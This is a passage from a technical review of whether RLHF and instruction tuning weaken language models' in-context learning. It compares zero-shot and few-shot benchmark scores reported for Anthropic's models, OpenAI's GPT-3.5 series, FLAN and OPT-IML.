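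The models had received extra training on Python and were tested on programming problems from HumanEval and QuixBugs. With the prompt, the smaller models did significantly worse than without it, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused the smaller models. The problems were worded as requests only in the test with the prompt, so it is unclear from the scores whether the prompt or the wording made the difference.

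By contrast, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a story passage. The drop was similar at every model size. The layout of the passages affected accuracy far more than the prompt did. The original dataset has typing errors and odd spacing, and models did much better on a cleaned-up version.

A long prompt takes up part of the input window and costs computation each time someone uses it. Askell and colleagues therefore also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there, a method they call context distillation. It works as follows:

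1. Put the prompt in front of a piece of text and run the 52B model on both.
2. At each token of the text, store the 50 continuations that the model considers most probable, with their probabilities.
3. Give the text without the prompt to the model in training, and adjust its weights until its predictions resemble the stored ones.

The quantity that training minimises is a KL divergence:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

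C is the prompt and X is the text. The first distribution comes from the original model with the prompt, and the second comes from the model being trained, without the prompt. Half of the text came from the pretraining data and half from questions and answers on Stack Exchange. The 52B model supplied the stored predictions for all seven model sizes.

Askell and colleagues use counting to illustrate how ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would differ from context distillation. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model given that prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns to count, but would not be particularly likely to begin a new text with 64. Context distillation aims for the first behaviour, making the model act as though it had just read the prompt.

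Distillation also slightly reduced accuracy on Lambada at every size. In conversation, people preferred the model with the actual prompt to the distilled one about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues warned that the small losses from these mild methods did not mean that more intensive training would also do little harm.

### RLHF without demonstrations

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) began reinforcement learning from the distilled models. Nobody wrote demonstrations for the models to imitate, so there was no separate instruction-tuning stage. But the comparisons below are with the plain base models, so the change they measure includes the effect of distillation.

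Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, nearly always a 52B one, and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse one. Most of the paper's results come from a dataset of about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The team used these comparisons to train preference models, which do the same job as OpenAI's reward model, and then used PPO to train language models to write responses that the preference models scored more highly.

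The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, had a weight of only 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's default. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be completely unnecessary. If a weak penalty were enough to cause the performance losses that OpenAI saw, these models should have lost at least as much.

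### Scores with and without examples

The team tested the models on seven benchmarks, with and without examples in the prompt. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA ask school-level science questions, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. The other two are HellaSwag, which OpenAI also used, and Lambada. Each few-shot prompt contained the k questions that came before the test question in the benchmark's validation set.

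RLHF lowered the mean zero-shot accuracy of the smaller models, and Bai and colleagues describe these models' losses across a wide variety of tests as severe. The 13B and 52B models performed better than their base models zero-shot, an improvement the paper calls an "alignment bonus", and "the same at few-shot evaluations". Bai and colleagues place the change from loss to gain at about 10B parameters, but the series has no models between 2.7B and 13B, so the change could occur anywhere in that range.

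At the larger sizes, RLHF raised the zero-shot score on every benchmark except TriviaQA. The few-shot result is less clear because Bai and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their list of contributions, they write that the large models performed the same few-shot as they did before RLHF. In their summary of the evaluations, which covers zero-shot and few-shot results together, they write that the large models beat the base models on everything but TriviaQA. Both can be true if the few-shot gains were very small, or if a loss on TriviaQA cancelled them out in the average. They report these results mainly as plots, which makes small differences hard to check.

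Neither description fits a strict trade-off. At 13B and 52B, RLHF raises the zero-shot score (T₀ > B₀) and leaves the few-shot score roughly unchanged (Tₖ ≈ Bₖ). The gain from examples therefore shrinks by about T₀ − B₀, but only because the zero-shot score rose, which is not a loss of in-context learning.

The smaller models do not show a strict trade-off on average either, since their zero-shot accuracy fell. TriviaQA does not show one at the larger sizes, since its zero-shot score did not improve. If the first description is accurate, there could still be a small trade-off on one of the other six benchmarks despite a flat few-shot mean.

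Examples remained useful after tuning. Bai and colleagues suggest that a truly helpful model should do as well from an instruction as an untuned model does from examples (T₀ = Bₖ), but they write that their models are very far from this. Even on TruthfulQA, where the few-shot comparison used 50 examples, RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap between B₀ and Bₖ. If tuning did not change the few-shot score, examples would still add slightly more than half of what they added before.

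### Programming after RLHF

RLHF's effect on programming also depended on model size. The team took models with extra training on Python and applied RLHF using conversations that contained hardly any code. HumanEval scores generally fell for the smaller models and rose for the larger ones. At 52B, the team let each model make up to 100 attempts at a problem and chose the best of ten sampling settings for each model and number of attempts. The RLHF model solved more problems than the model it started from at every number of attempts tested.

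The gains were modest, however. When the team prompted the base model with a set of helpful conversations that included a couple of coding examples, it did slightly better than the RLHF model did without them. The comparison doesn't include the RLHF model with the same prompt, so we can't tell from it whether RLHF had made the model worse at using those conversations.

Another experiment put faulty code into the prompt, which typically makes a model's own code worse. The RLHF models did no better with these prompts than the models they were trained from. Bai and colleagues had hoped that a helpful model would try to write correct code anyway.

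### What the benchmarks could detect

Five of the seven benchmarks are multiple choice, and the set does not include reading comprehension or translation, two of the written-answer tasks on which OpenAI's 175B model lost most. TriviaQA, which requires a fact without offering a choice of answers, is the only benchmark that did not improve. A single exception is weak evidence, but a set with more tasks of this kind might well have produced a less favourable mean.

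For MMLU, OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests, the prompt listed the possible answers before asking for one. Bai and colleagues found that this tends to help large models and hurt small ones, so scores can appear to jump at a certain size. They call the resulting curve arguably misleading. The base and tuned models had the same prompt format, so the format alone cannot explain why RLHF raised a score at one size and lowered it at another. It could still exaggerate that difference if RLHF made the large models better at answering questions in this format.

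The Lambada prompts differed between the zero-shot and few-shot settings. The zero-shot prompt stopped before the passage's last word, while the few-shot prompt presented the missing word as a blank to fill in, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-3. The gain from adding examples therefore includes the effect of the new format. The format change does not affect the comparison between base and tuned models within each setting, which shows whether tuning lowered the few-shot score.

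Fixed formats can also make a tuned model look worse than it is. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of text a model is likely to write, and Bai and colleagues point out that this range may exclude every valid answer to a test. In an extreme case, when they measured gender bias, their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a word such as "father" or "lady". These probabilities were so small that noise would have dominated the measurement, so the team had to reword the test.

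### Do larger models forget less?

A network that learns a second task can lose its ability to do the first, because training changes weights that the first task relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) reports that, among networks that learned tasks one after another, large pretrained ones resisted forgetting much better than those trained from scratch. This resistance improved systematically with the size of both the model and its pretraining dataset.

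Bai and colleagues expect this to help explain their results. If RLHF is the second task, a 52B model should keep more of what it learned in pretraining than a model with a few hundred million parameters. In 2021, Askell and colleagues had suggested a link between forgetting and the alignment tax.

Forgetting plausibly explains the losses, but it doesn't fully explain the gains. A model that forgot nothing would only keep its old zero-shot score, and the 13B and 52B models improved on theirs. They must have become better at using what they already knew. For programming, Bai and colleagues presume that RLHF improved the models' general ability to follow instructions, and the same could apply to the question-answering tests. The base model also did well on HumanEval when given a good prompt, which suggests that much of the ability was there before RLHF.

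The RLHF models were worse than the Python-trained models they came from at predicting the text of answers on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers' questions, but better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. Bai and colleagues attribute the poorer predictions to training for a different objective. Whatever the cause, a model can get worse at predicting text, the task it was pretrained on, without a matching fall in its benchmark scores.

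Other factors also varied with model size in these experiments. The preference data came almost entirely from 52B models, so the preference models were trained on little text like that produced by smaller models. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the difference between large and small models. They also found small models generally harder to train stably, and left the 3B model out of the programming tests for that reason. In context distillation, the small models were trained to match a much larger model, while the 52B model was trained to match itself. Some of the small models' losses may therefore come from a training recipe that suited the largest model best. Collecting new preference data separately for each size would help test this.

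*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) presents evidence that a network's width, roughly the number of values it computes at each layer, has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting. Width and depth increase together throughout Anthropic's series, from 4 layers and a width of 512 in the smallest model to 64 layers and a width of 8,192 in the largest, so comparing these models cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

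Ramasesh and colleagues studied image classification and language modelling, so it is unclear how far their conclusions apply to RLHF. In OpenAI's results, larger models lost more zero-shot performance on SQuADv2, and larger models also lose more in some later open-weight families. Size may help a model tolerate RLHF, but it evidently does not guarantee this.

### The two companies' recipes

The recipes behind OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's gains differed in several ways:

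| | OpenAI's PPO models | Anthropic's RLHF models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175B | 52B |
| Training before reinforcement learning | Labellers' demonstrations, mixed with 10% pretraining text | Context distillation, with half the text from pretraining data |
| Largest preference or reward model used | 6B | 52B |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | About 31,000 from customers | About 137,000 from crowdworkers' conversations and 369,000 written by a language model |

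Different benchmarks cannot explain all of the disagreement, because both teams used HellaSwag. Plain PPO lowered the zero-shot score of OpenAI's 175B model there by 3.8 points, while RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's 13B and 52B models.

Anthropic did not train its assistants on demonstrations, but this probably matters less than it might seem, because most of the drops in few-shot performance that OpenAI's models showed on written tasks appeared only after reinforcement learning.

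The size of the reward model is a more plausible explanation. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models were more robust, meaning it was harder for a policy to raise its score without writing better responses. Policies trained against smaller preference models eventually received poor scores from the 52B preference model. OpenAI trained its 175B policy against a 6B reward model, so the policy may have drifted further towards responses that scored well without being better. But these experiments measured preference scores, not benchmark accuracy, and neither team tried the other's training method on its own models.

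## The GPT-3.5 models: the source of the trade-off claim

The idea that RLHF trades in-context learning for zero-shot ability spread through *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, an essay that Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) released on 11 December, less than a month after ChatGPT came out. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described its 2022 results that way. Fu was at the University of Edinburgh and did the work at the Allen Institute for AI. The three wanted to help others reproduce OpenAI's models, so they tried to trace each ability to a stage of training. They concluded that in-context learning came from pretraining and that later tuning had weakened it.

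### Four models and how OpenAI trained them

The claim concerns four models from the series that OpenAI called GPT-3.5. The table shows how Fu, Peng and Khot thought each one had changed:

| Model | Release in 2022 | Main tuning method | In-context learning | Zero-shot ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Test version, between April and July | None, if it is a true base model | Strongest of the four | Weaker than text-davinci-002 |
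| text-davinci-002 | May or June | Supervised tuning | Partly lost | Improved |
| text-davinci-003 | November | RLHF | Partly recovered | Improved further |
| ChatGPT | November | RLHF on dialogue | Nearly all lost | Not compared |

OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning to make text-davinci-002. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, an article from a company that supplies training data, OpenAI tuned it on demonstrations written by people and on highly rated model outputs. Labellers rated responses from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI kept only those rated 7 out of 7 and trained the model to imitate them, as it did with the demonstrations. Human preferences therefore shaped the model only by determining which responses it copied. Responses with lower ratings had no effect on it, whereas RLHF also uses the scores of mediocre responses to adjust the model.

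OpenAI and Scale both report that text-davinci-003 was the first GPT-3.5 model OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model. As in InstructGPT, supervised tuning on demonstrations came before PPO. Some outsiders had assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model until OpenAI published a description of its models.

The starting point of these models is less certain. OpenAI listed code-davinci-002 as a base model, and Fu, Peng and Khot treat it as the common ancestor of the other three. But they also think it "very likely" that OpenAI had already tuned code-davinci-002 on instructions. They have only indirect evidence for this: an earlier code model could reason but handled ordinary text badly, an earlier instruction-tuned model handled ordinary text well but reasoned badly, and code-davinci-002 could do both. If they are right, comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 measures the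 effect of further instruction tuning on an already tuned model, and gives little evidence about the effect of the first round.

They also doubted that code-davinci-002 came from the original GPT-3. Its training data ran to 2021, while GPT-3's web data ended in 2019, and its context window was 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048. The InstructGPT results may therefore not generalize well to this family, because those experiments all started from GPT-3 models.

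### The argument of the essay

Fu, Peng and Khot claim a strict trade-off for text-davinci-002. They write that it is better than code-davinci-002 when the prompt contains no demonstrations and worse when it contains a few. They doubt that OpenAI intended this trade-off and describe it as a side effect of supervised instruction tuning, which they call the alignment tax. The best-known statement of the trade-off is therefore about a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning, so people who cite it as evidence that RLHF damages in-context learning attribute the effect to the wrong training stage.

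In the essay, the RLHF model text-davinci-003 recovers some of the in-context learning ability lost in supervised tuning, though it remains behind code-davinci-002. Fu, Peng and Khot suggest that this is because OpenAI mixed ordinary language modelling into the reinforcement-learning stage, a method that Ouyang and colleagues called PPO-ptx. This would fit the InstructGPT results, in which added pretraining text restored most of the few-shot scores. However, Fu, Peng and Khot inferred the use of PPO-ptx from the InstructGPT paper. They write "presumably" in one passage, and in another they are unsure whether the recovery was a by-product of RLHF or of something else.

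The essay also conflicts with the InstructGPT scores on which training stage caused the loss. In OpenAI's 175B models, supervised tuning left most few-shot scores nearly intact, and the larger losses appeared after reinforcement learning. In the essay, the loss appears after supervised tuning, and reinforcement learning reverses part of it. Both could be true of the models they describe, since text-davinci-002 probably had a different base model and also learned from highly rated model outputs, but they cannot both describe what supervised tuning does in general.

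The claim about ChatGPT is the strongest and has the least evidence. Fu, Peng and Khot thought that ChatGPT had lost nearly all of its in-context learning in exchange for the ability to keep track of a conversation, because demonstrations in the prompt seemed to affect it less than they affected text-davinci-003. ChatGPT was not yet available through OpenAI's API, so standard benchmarks were hard to run. The three also noticed that ChatGPT was so wordy that users had to ask explicitly for a one-sentence answer. A casual user could easily have mistaken this wordiness for a failure to use the examples.

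One of their anecdotes suggests that information in the prompt still had some influence on the GPT-3.5 models. When they told the model that Darth Vader had won the 2020 election, it still named Joe Biden as president. When they changed the election year to 2024, it named Darth Vader as president in 2026. The prompt worked when it did not contradict what the model had already learned. This was one exchange, with no base model for comparison, and they did not present it as a test of in-context learning.

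Fu, Peng and Khot wrote that their comparison of text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT drew on the collective experience of the community and was "not very statistically strict". In a list of questions and answers at the end of the essay, they graded several of their claims as conclusions, hypotheses or educated guesses. The trade-off between in-context learning and zero-shot ability is not in that list, but earlier in the essay they called it "very likely" that instruction tuning caused this trade-off in text-davinci-002.

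They also argued that tuning brings out abilities the model already has, and rated this a very strong hypothesis, mainly because tuning used so little data. OpenAI had reported about 77,000 items of instruction data, far less than the pretraining text, and tuning Google's Flan-PaLM took only 0.4% as much computation as pretraining it. If so little training can bring out an existing ability, it could also suppress one without erasing it. On that reading, text-davinci-002 would still have been able to learn from examples but less likely to do so.

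### Laptop reviews with and without examples

Three months later, in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine language-understanding tasks. Their tests included both settings. By then OpenAI had released gpt-3.5-turbo, an API model that it described as an improvement on text-davinci-003, optimised for chat. It was the closest model to ChatGPT that outsiders could test systematically.

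One of the datasets consists of laptop reviews from SemEval, a series of shared tests for language software, and asks whether the opinion in a review is favourable. Ye and colleagues gave the models either no examples or three. In the table, the changes are measured from code-davinci-002:

| Model | Zero-shot | Three-shot | Zero-shot change | Three-shot change | Example gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
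| code-davinci-002 | 92.88 | 97.00 | | | +4.12 |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.38 | 85.41 | −6.50 | −11.59 | −0.97 |
| text-davinci-003 | 83.84 | 85.91 | −9.04 | −11.09 | +2.07 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 85.57 | 90.75 | −7.31 | −6.25 | +5.18 |

None of the three tuned models shows a strict trade-off on this task. They all score below code-davinci-002 with examples, which fits the essay's claim, but they also score below it zero-shot, where tuning was supposed to help. RLHF also did not improve zero-shot performance over supervised tuning, since text-davinci-003 scored 2.5 points lower than text-davinci-002.

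The first three models' gains from examples follow the order in the essay. Examples helped code-davinci-002, did nothing for text-davinci-002 and helped text-davinci-003 a little. The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, gained 5.2 points from three examples, more than any of the others, although the essay's order implies that it should have gained almost nothing. Training a GPT-3.5 model for chat therefore need not stop it from using examples, though OpenAI may have changed its chat model between December and the release of gpt-3.5-turbo, so this result doesn't prove that the first ChatGPT used them equally well.

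The scores for code-davinci-002 are the least reliable in the table, because Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 items. If the scores behave like accuracies, their standard errors are about 2.6 points for zero-shot and 1.7 for three-shot, so the gain of 4.1 points from examples could easily be due to chance. Its zero-shot lead over text-davinci-002 is at most two and a half standard errors, while its three-shot lead is at least three. If the 100 sampled reviews were unusually easy, that would also have raised both of its scores, making it look better than the tuned models in both settings.

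Ye and colleagues also chose their prompts for performance. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it makes the zero-shot setting less like ordinary use. A carefully chosen instruction may already tell a base model what form the answer should take, which is much of what instruction tuning would otherwise contribute. The high zero-shot score of code-davinci-002 may be partly due to these prompts, or to the earlier instruction tuning that Fu, Peng and Khot suspected. The score doesn't show that a user with a hastily written request would have done better with code-davinci-002.

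### Did text-davinci-002 stop using examples?

Three examples made text-davinci-002 slightly worse on the laptop reviews, which was unusual for this model. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) reports the model's scores on ten reasoning datasets, with and without examples. The few-shot score is higher on nine of them, by 2.4 to 11.6 points, and equal on the tenth, where the model got almost everything wrong either way. The mean gain is 5.6 points.

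The researchers repeated the comparison with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A zero-shot prompt can ask for these steps, and a few-shot prompt can show them in its solved examples. The examples now helped on all ten datasets, by 6.8 points on average and by up to 13. So text-davinci-002 had not lost the ability to benefit from examples, though it may have benefited less than code-davinci-002. A fair comparison would require testing both models with the same prompts on the same questions.

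Part of the gain in the first comparison probably comes from an unhelpful zero-shot prompt, which consisted of the question followed by "The answer is". The choice of zero-shot prompt could matter far more than the presence of examples. On one dataset, text-davinci-002 scored 0.2% from the question alone and 0.2% after examples that gave only final answers. When the prompt asked for reasoning but contained no examples, the score was 57.6%, and worked examples added just 1.4 points to that. Depending on which two prompts a tester chose, the same model on the same questions would seem to get everything from examples, or nothing. (Going from the bare question to worked examples raises the score by 58.8 points.)

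On two of the ten datasets, asking for reasoning lowered the zero-shot score, once by 8 points. No single prompt was best in every case, so a model's "zero-shot ability" is hard to separate from the tester's skill or luck in choosing a prompt.

### Few-shot scores on larger benchmarks

Results on much larger test sets support at least the few-shot half of the essay's account of the two text-davinci models. Five months after the essay, Fu, Peng, Khot and three other colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023), which collected the scores of 19 language models on reasoning benchmarks, mostly with few-shot chain-of-thought prompts. The GPT-3.5 models' results below are from three benchmarks: MMLU, the set of exam questions; BIG-Bench Hard, about 6,500 problems in 23 sets that test language and symbolic reasoning; and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

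| Few-shot score | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.5 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 73.7 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| GSM8K | 66.6 | 55.4 | not given | 74.9 |

Text-davinci-002 scores 4.5 points lower than code-davinci-002 on MMLU, 6.5 lower on BIG-Bench Hard and 11.2 lower on GSM8K. The first two losses are about eight times their standard errors if we treat the questions as independent, so sampling noise does not explain them. The RLHF model text-davinci-003 recovers the whole loss on MMLU and slightly more than half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. These results are the best evidence for the essay's claim that performance fell and then partly recovered.

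But this drop isn't evidence of a trade-off, because there are no zero-shot scores to compare it with. A model that had only become somewhat worse at reasoning would show the same drop. The essay lists weaker reasoning as a second drawback of tuning text-davinci-002, and all three benchmarks test reasoning. MMLU questions and word problems also make sense without examples, so a model can do well on them without learning anything new from the prompt.

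The chat model again does much better than the essay implies. It beats code-davinci-002 by 2.8 points on MMLU and 8.3 on GSM8K, and trails it only on BIG-Bench Hard, by 3.6. If chat training had made the model unable to use examples, it still reached these scores without them. In December, Fu, Peng and Khot had concluded that neither kind of tuning could beat code-davinci-002 on many tasks. By May, Fu, Ou and colleagues encouraged developers of open models to explore RLHF and suggested that it might bring LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, close to ChatGPT's level.

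They based this advice partly on the fact that five of the six leading models in their table had gone through RLHF. That is weak evidence, because those models also differ from the rest in size and training data. Comparing code-davinci-002 with gpt-3.5-turbo is more informative, since they regarded the second as an RLHF model built on the first. But they tested gpt-3.5-turbo themselves and took the scores of the three davinci models from earlier papers, chiefly an appendix to *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* by Chung and colleagues (2022). A difference of two or three points could therefore come from the prompts or from how software extracted the answers.

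Fu, Ou and colleagues left out zero-shot tests because they considered few-shot prompts usable for both base and tuned models, whereas zero-shot prompts suit tuned models better and may underestimate base ones. Leaving them out is sensible for ranking models, but this bias against base models would exaggerate the zero-shot improvement in any test of the trade-off.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

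Even with a perfect set of four scores for these models, the cause of any difference would be uncertain. OpenAI warned that two of its models trained by the same method might have learned from different data, because it generally used the best datasets available at the time. It also did not disclose the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* describes text-davinci-002 as a 175B model, *Chain-of-Thought Hub* lists a question mark for the size, and Fu, Peng and Khot made an "educated guess" that the base model was larger than GPT-3.

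The chat model's lead on GSM8K is especially hard to interpret because outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI tuned the model on the benchmark's published training problems. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, lists it as a legacy model that is still available, so researchers could measure how much it gains from examples in the prompt on newer tasks. To find out what tuning changed, they would also need code-davinci-002 and a record of the training steps between the two models.

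OpenAI had such access for its next model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF, so we know which base model the tuned one came from. Some scores rose and others fell, with no significant difference on average. On AP Calculus BC, an American school exam, the RLHF model scored 9 percentage points lower. With so many exams, a drop on one would be expected even if RLHF had no overall effect, and the similar averages make a large general alignment tax unlikely. But each model has only one score per exam, so the results don't show whether RLHF changed how much GPT-4 gained from examples in the prompt.

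## Instruction tuning on collections of language tasks

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at Google and Meta ran experiments that are easier to interpret than comparisons of the GPT-3.5 models. They started from base models whose history they knew, used only supervised training and no RLHF, and often published scores with and without examples in the prompt. Any loss of in-context learning in these models must therefore have come from instruction tuning.

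### Rewriting datasets as instructions

The experiments share a design that Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used to train the model FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took 62 existing datasets, such as translated sentences and film reviews with sentiment labels, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. A template turns an item from the dataset into a prompt, for example by putting "Please translate this sentence to French" before an English sentence. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, such as asking for a film review with a given sentiment. The team then tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, on a mixture of these prompts for less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

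Testing a model on the kinds of task it was tuned on would measure little more than ordinary supervised learning. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and held out a whole cluster at a time. To test natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), they excluded both inference and paraphrase datasets from tuning, because the two tasks are similar. Each held-out cluster needed its own tuned model, so "FLAN" refers to a set of models.

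For prompts with examples, they repeated the instruction for every example. If instruct(x) is the instruction filled in with input x, and y is an answer, the prompt is:

```
instruct(x₁) y₁  instruct(x₂) y₂  ...  instruct(xₖ) yₖ  instruct(x)
```

They used this format, with up to 16 examples, in both tuning and testing. FLAN's few-shot scores therefore show the effect of tuning on data that includes few-shot prompts, but none for the type of task being tested.

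### FLAN with and without examples

Most attention went to a comparison with GPT-3, which FLAN beat zero-shot on 20 of 25 datasets. For the trade-off, the relevant comparison is with LaMDA-PT. Wei and colleagues published all four scores for six translation tests and four tests of writing text from structured data. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, list them for 14 classification tasks. The means are as follows, with gains calculated before rounding:

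| Group of tests | B₀ | Bₖ | T₀ | Tₖ | Example gain, LaMDA-PT | Example gain, FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 classification tasks (accuracy) | 50.5 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 64.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 6 translation tests (BLEU) | 10.0 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 data-to-text tests (word overlap) | 8.8 | 59.4 | 48.9 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 11.7 |

On the classification tasks, tuning raised both the zero-shot and few-shot scores by 10 to 11 points, so the gain from examples barely changed. On translation, the gain fell from 21.7 points to 2.0, although the few-shot score rose slightly. LaMDA-PT could already translate before tuning, but without examples it mostly failed to identify translation as the task. After tuning, the instruction could identify the task in place of the five examples.

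Four of the 24 tests meet the definition of a strict trade-off, and in two of them the few-shot score fell by less than half a point. In the third, translation into Romanian, the zero-shot score rose by 13.2 points and the few-shot score fell by 2.4. In the fourth, WNLI, an inference task that tests what pronouns refer to, the zero-shot score rose by 4.7 points and the few-shot score fell by 9.4. WNLI has only 71 validation questions, so that fall amounts to about seven answers.

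The comparison somewhat favours FLAN because LaMDA-PT received prompts that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3, and usually fewer examples (in translation, five against FLAN's nine or eleven). A rise of about a point in a few-shot score is therefore not good evidence of improvement. The table shows no sign of a general loss, though, and the few-shot improvement on classification tasks is too large for the extra examples to plausibly be masking a loss there.

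Including examples in the prompt also made FLAN less sensitive to the prompt's wording. On WebNLG, a data-to-text test, examples reduced the standard deviation of FLAN's score across templates from 4.7 to 2.2 points.

Instruction tuning did not help on every task. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT zero-shot on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution that ask the model to complete a sentence or passage. Wei and colleagues point out that these tasks already resemble pretraining, so an instruction is largely redundant.

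Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of model size by repeating the tuning at 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Zero-shot performance on held-out tasks rose substantially at the two largest sizes and fell at 8B and below. They suggest that learning about 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity. Anthropic's RLHF models changed from loss to gain at roughly the same size, so this kind of size effect does not require reinforcement learning. The threshold is not fixed, because later teams obtained large zero-shot gains from models of 1.3B and 3B with many more tuning tasks. The small FLAN models were tested only zero-shot, and their performance fell where the trade-off claim predicts a gain.

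### OPT-IML: tuning without demonstrations

FLAN's tuning data included demonstrations, so its results don't show what happens to a model tuned on instructions alone. Iyer and colleagues at Meta tested that case. They combined eight collections into a benchmark of 1,991 tasks and tuned OPT, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, at 30B and 175B parameters. After an experiment described below, they left demonstrations out of the tuning data for the final models. They added 5% pretraining text because adding up to 10% had improved scores on tasks not used in tuning. This gave the models a supervised version of the protection that OpenAI built into PPO-ptx.

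The researchers tested the models on several collections of tasks. The MMLU scores in the table belong to a variant called OPT-IML-Max, which they tuned on the entire benchmark and also made in a 1.3B-parameter size. The few-shot prompts contained five examples, or up to 32 in the first collection.

| Tests | Size | B₀ | Bₖ | T₀ | Tₖ | Example gain, OPT | Example gain, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
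| 14 standard tasks, GPT-3's style of prompt | 30B | 59.2 | 60.5 | 66.3 | 64.4 | 1.3 | −1.9 |
| | 175B | 61.4 | 69.9 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 12 PromptSource tasks | 30B | 44.9 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 50.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| | 175B | 46.5 | 48.8 | 53.2 | 55.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 14 tasks from FLAN's tests | 30B | 38.2 | 43.1 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 4.9 | −2.0 |
| | 175B | 39.7 | 45.8 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 Super-NaturalInstructions categories | 30B | 32.3 | 44.8 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 12.5 | −1.0 |
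| | 175B | 33.3 | 45.2 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 1.3B | 23.5 | 25.9 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 2.4 | −5.4 |
| | 30B | 24.2 | 26.1 | 46.3 | 43.2 | 1.9 | −3.1 |
| | 175B | 27.3 | 34.2 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 6.9 | −2.0 |

Tuning raises both scores in all eleven rows. The gain from examples shrinks in nine of them and is negative for the tuned model in six. On MMLU, the tuned 30B model scores higher without examples, but with them it still scores 17 points more than the base model does with the same examples. The gain is negative less often at 175B than at 30B, so the larger model handled prompts with examples better, even though its tuning data had lacked them.

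The averages for the first collection don't show several losses on single tasks. In nine of its 28 pairs of scores, the score without examples rose while the score with examples fell, though most of these trade-offs are small. The largest is on CB, an inference test, where the 175B model gained 23.2 points without examples and lost 16.4 with them. But scores on CB are erratic, since it has only 56 questions and OPT 30B scored 5.7% on it with examples, far below guessing. On the 14 tasks from FLAN's tests, which overlap with this collection and include CB, both scores rose in all 28 pairs.

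Iyer and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the prompts. The first collection uses a single prompt per task, originally engineered for GPT-3, whereas the FLAN scores are averages over seven to ten templates of varying quality. A base model does relatively well with a carefully engineered prompt, and much of what instruction tuning adds is the ability to handle less carefully written ones.

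The clearest loss of few-shot performance in these experiments is on MultiWoZ, a held-out task in which the model reads a conversation and records, in a fixed notation, what the customer has asked for so far. With five examples, OPT scored 87.6 at 30B and 79.9 at 175B before tuning, and 40.0 and 59.0 after. Without examples, neither version scored above about 12, evidently because the instruction alone doesn't convey the notation. The model has to learn the form of the answer almost entirely from the prompt's examples. The 30B model technically shows a strict trade-off, because its zero-shot score rose from 1.6 to 3.2, but that gain is far too small to offset the few-shot loss. Iyer and colleagues report the deterioration without explaining it.

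Their experiments on the composition of the data contain another hint of a trade-off. When they increased the number of task categories in tuning from 4 to 93, zero-shot scores on tasks not used in tuning improved, while few-shot results were mixed but tended to fall. Adding dialogue data, however, mainly hurt zero-shot performance. A share of only 0.5% lowered the zero-shot average from 46.0 to 44.8, while the five-shot average barely changed, from 57.6 to 57.5. The model had become worse at producing answers in a prescribed form, but examples in the prompt compensated for this.

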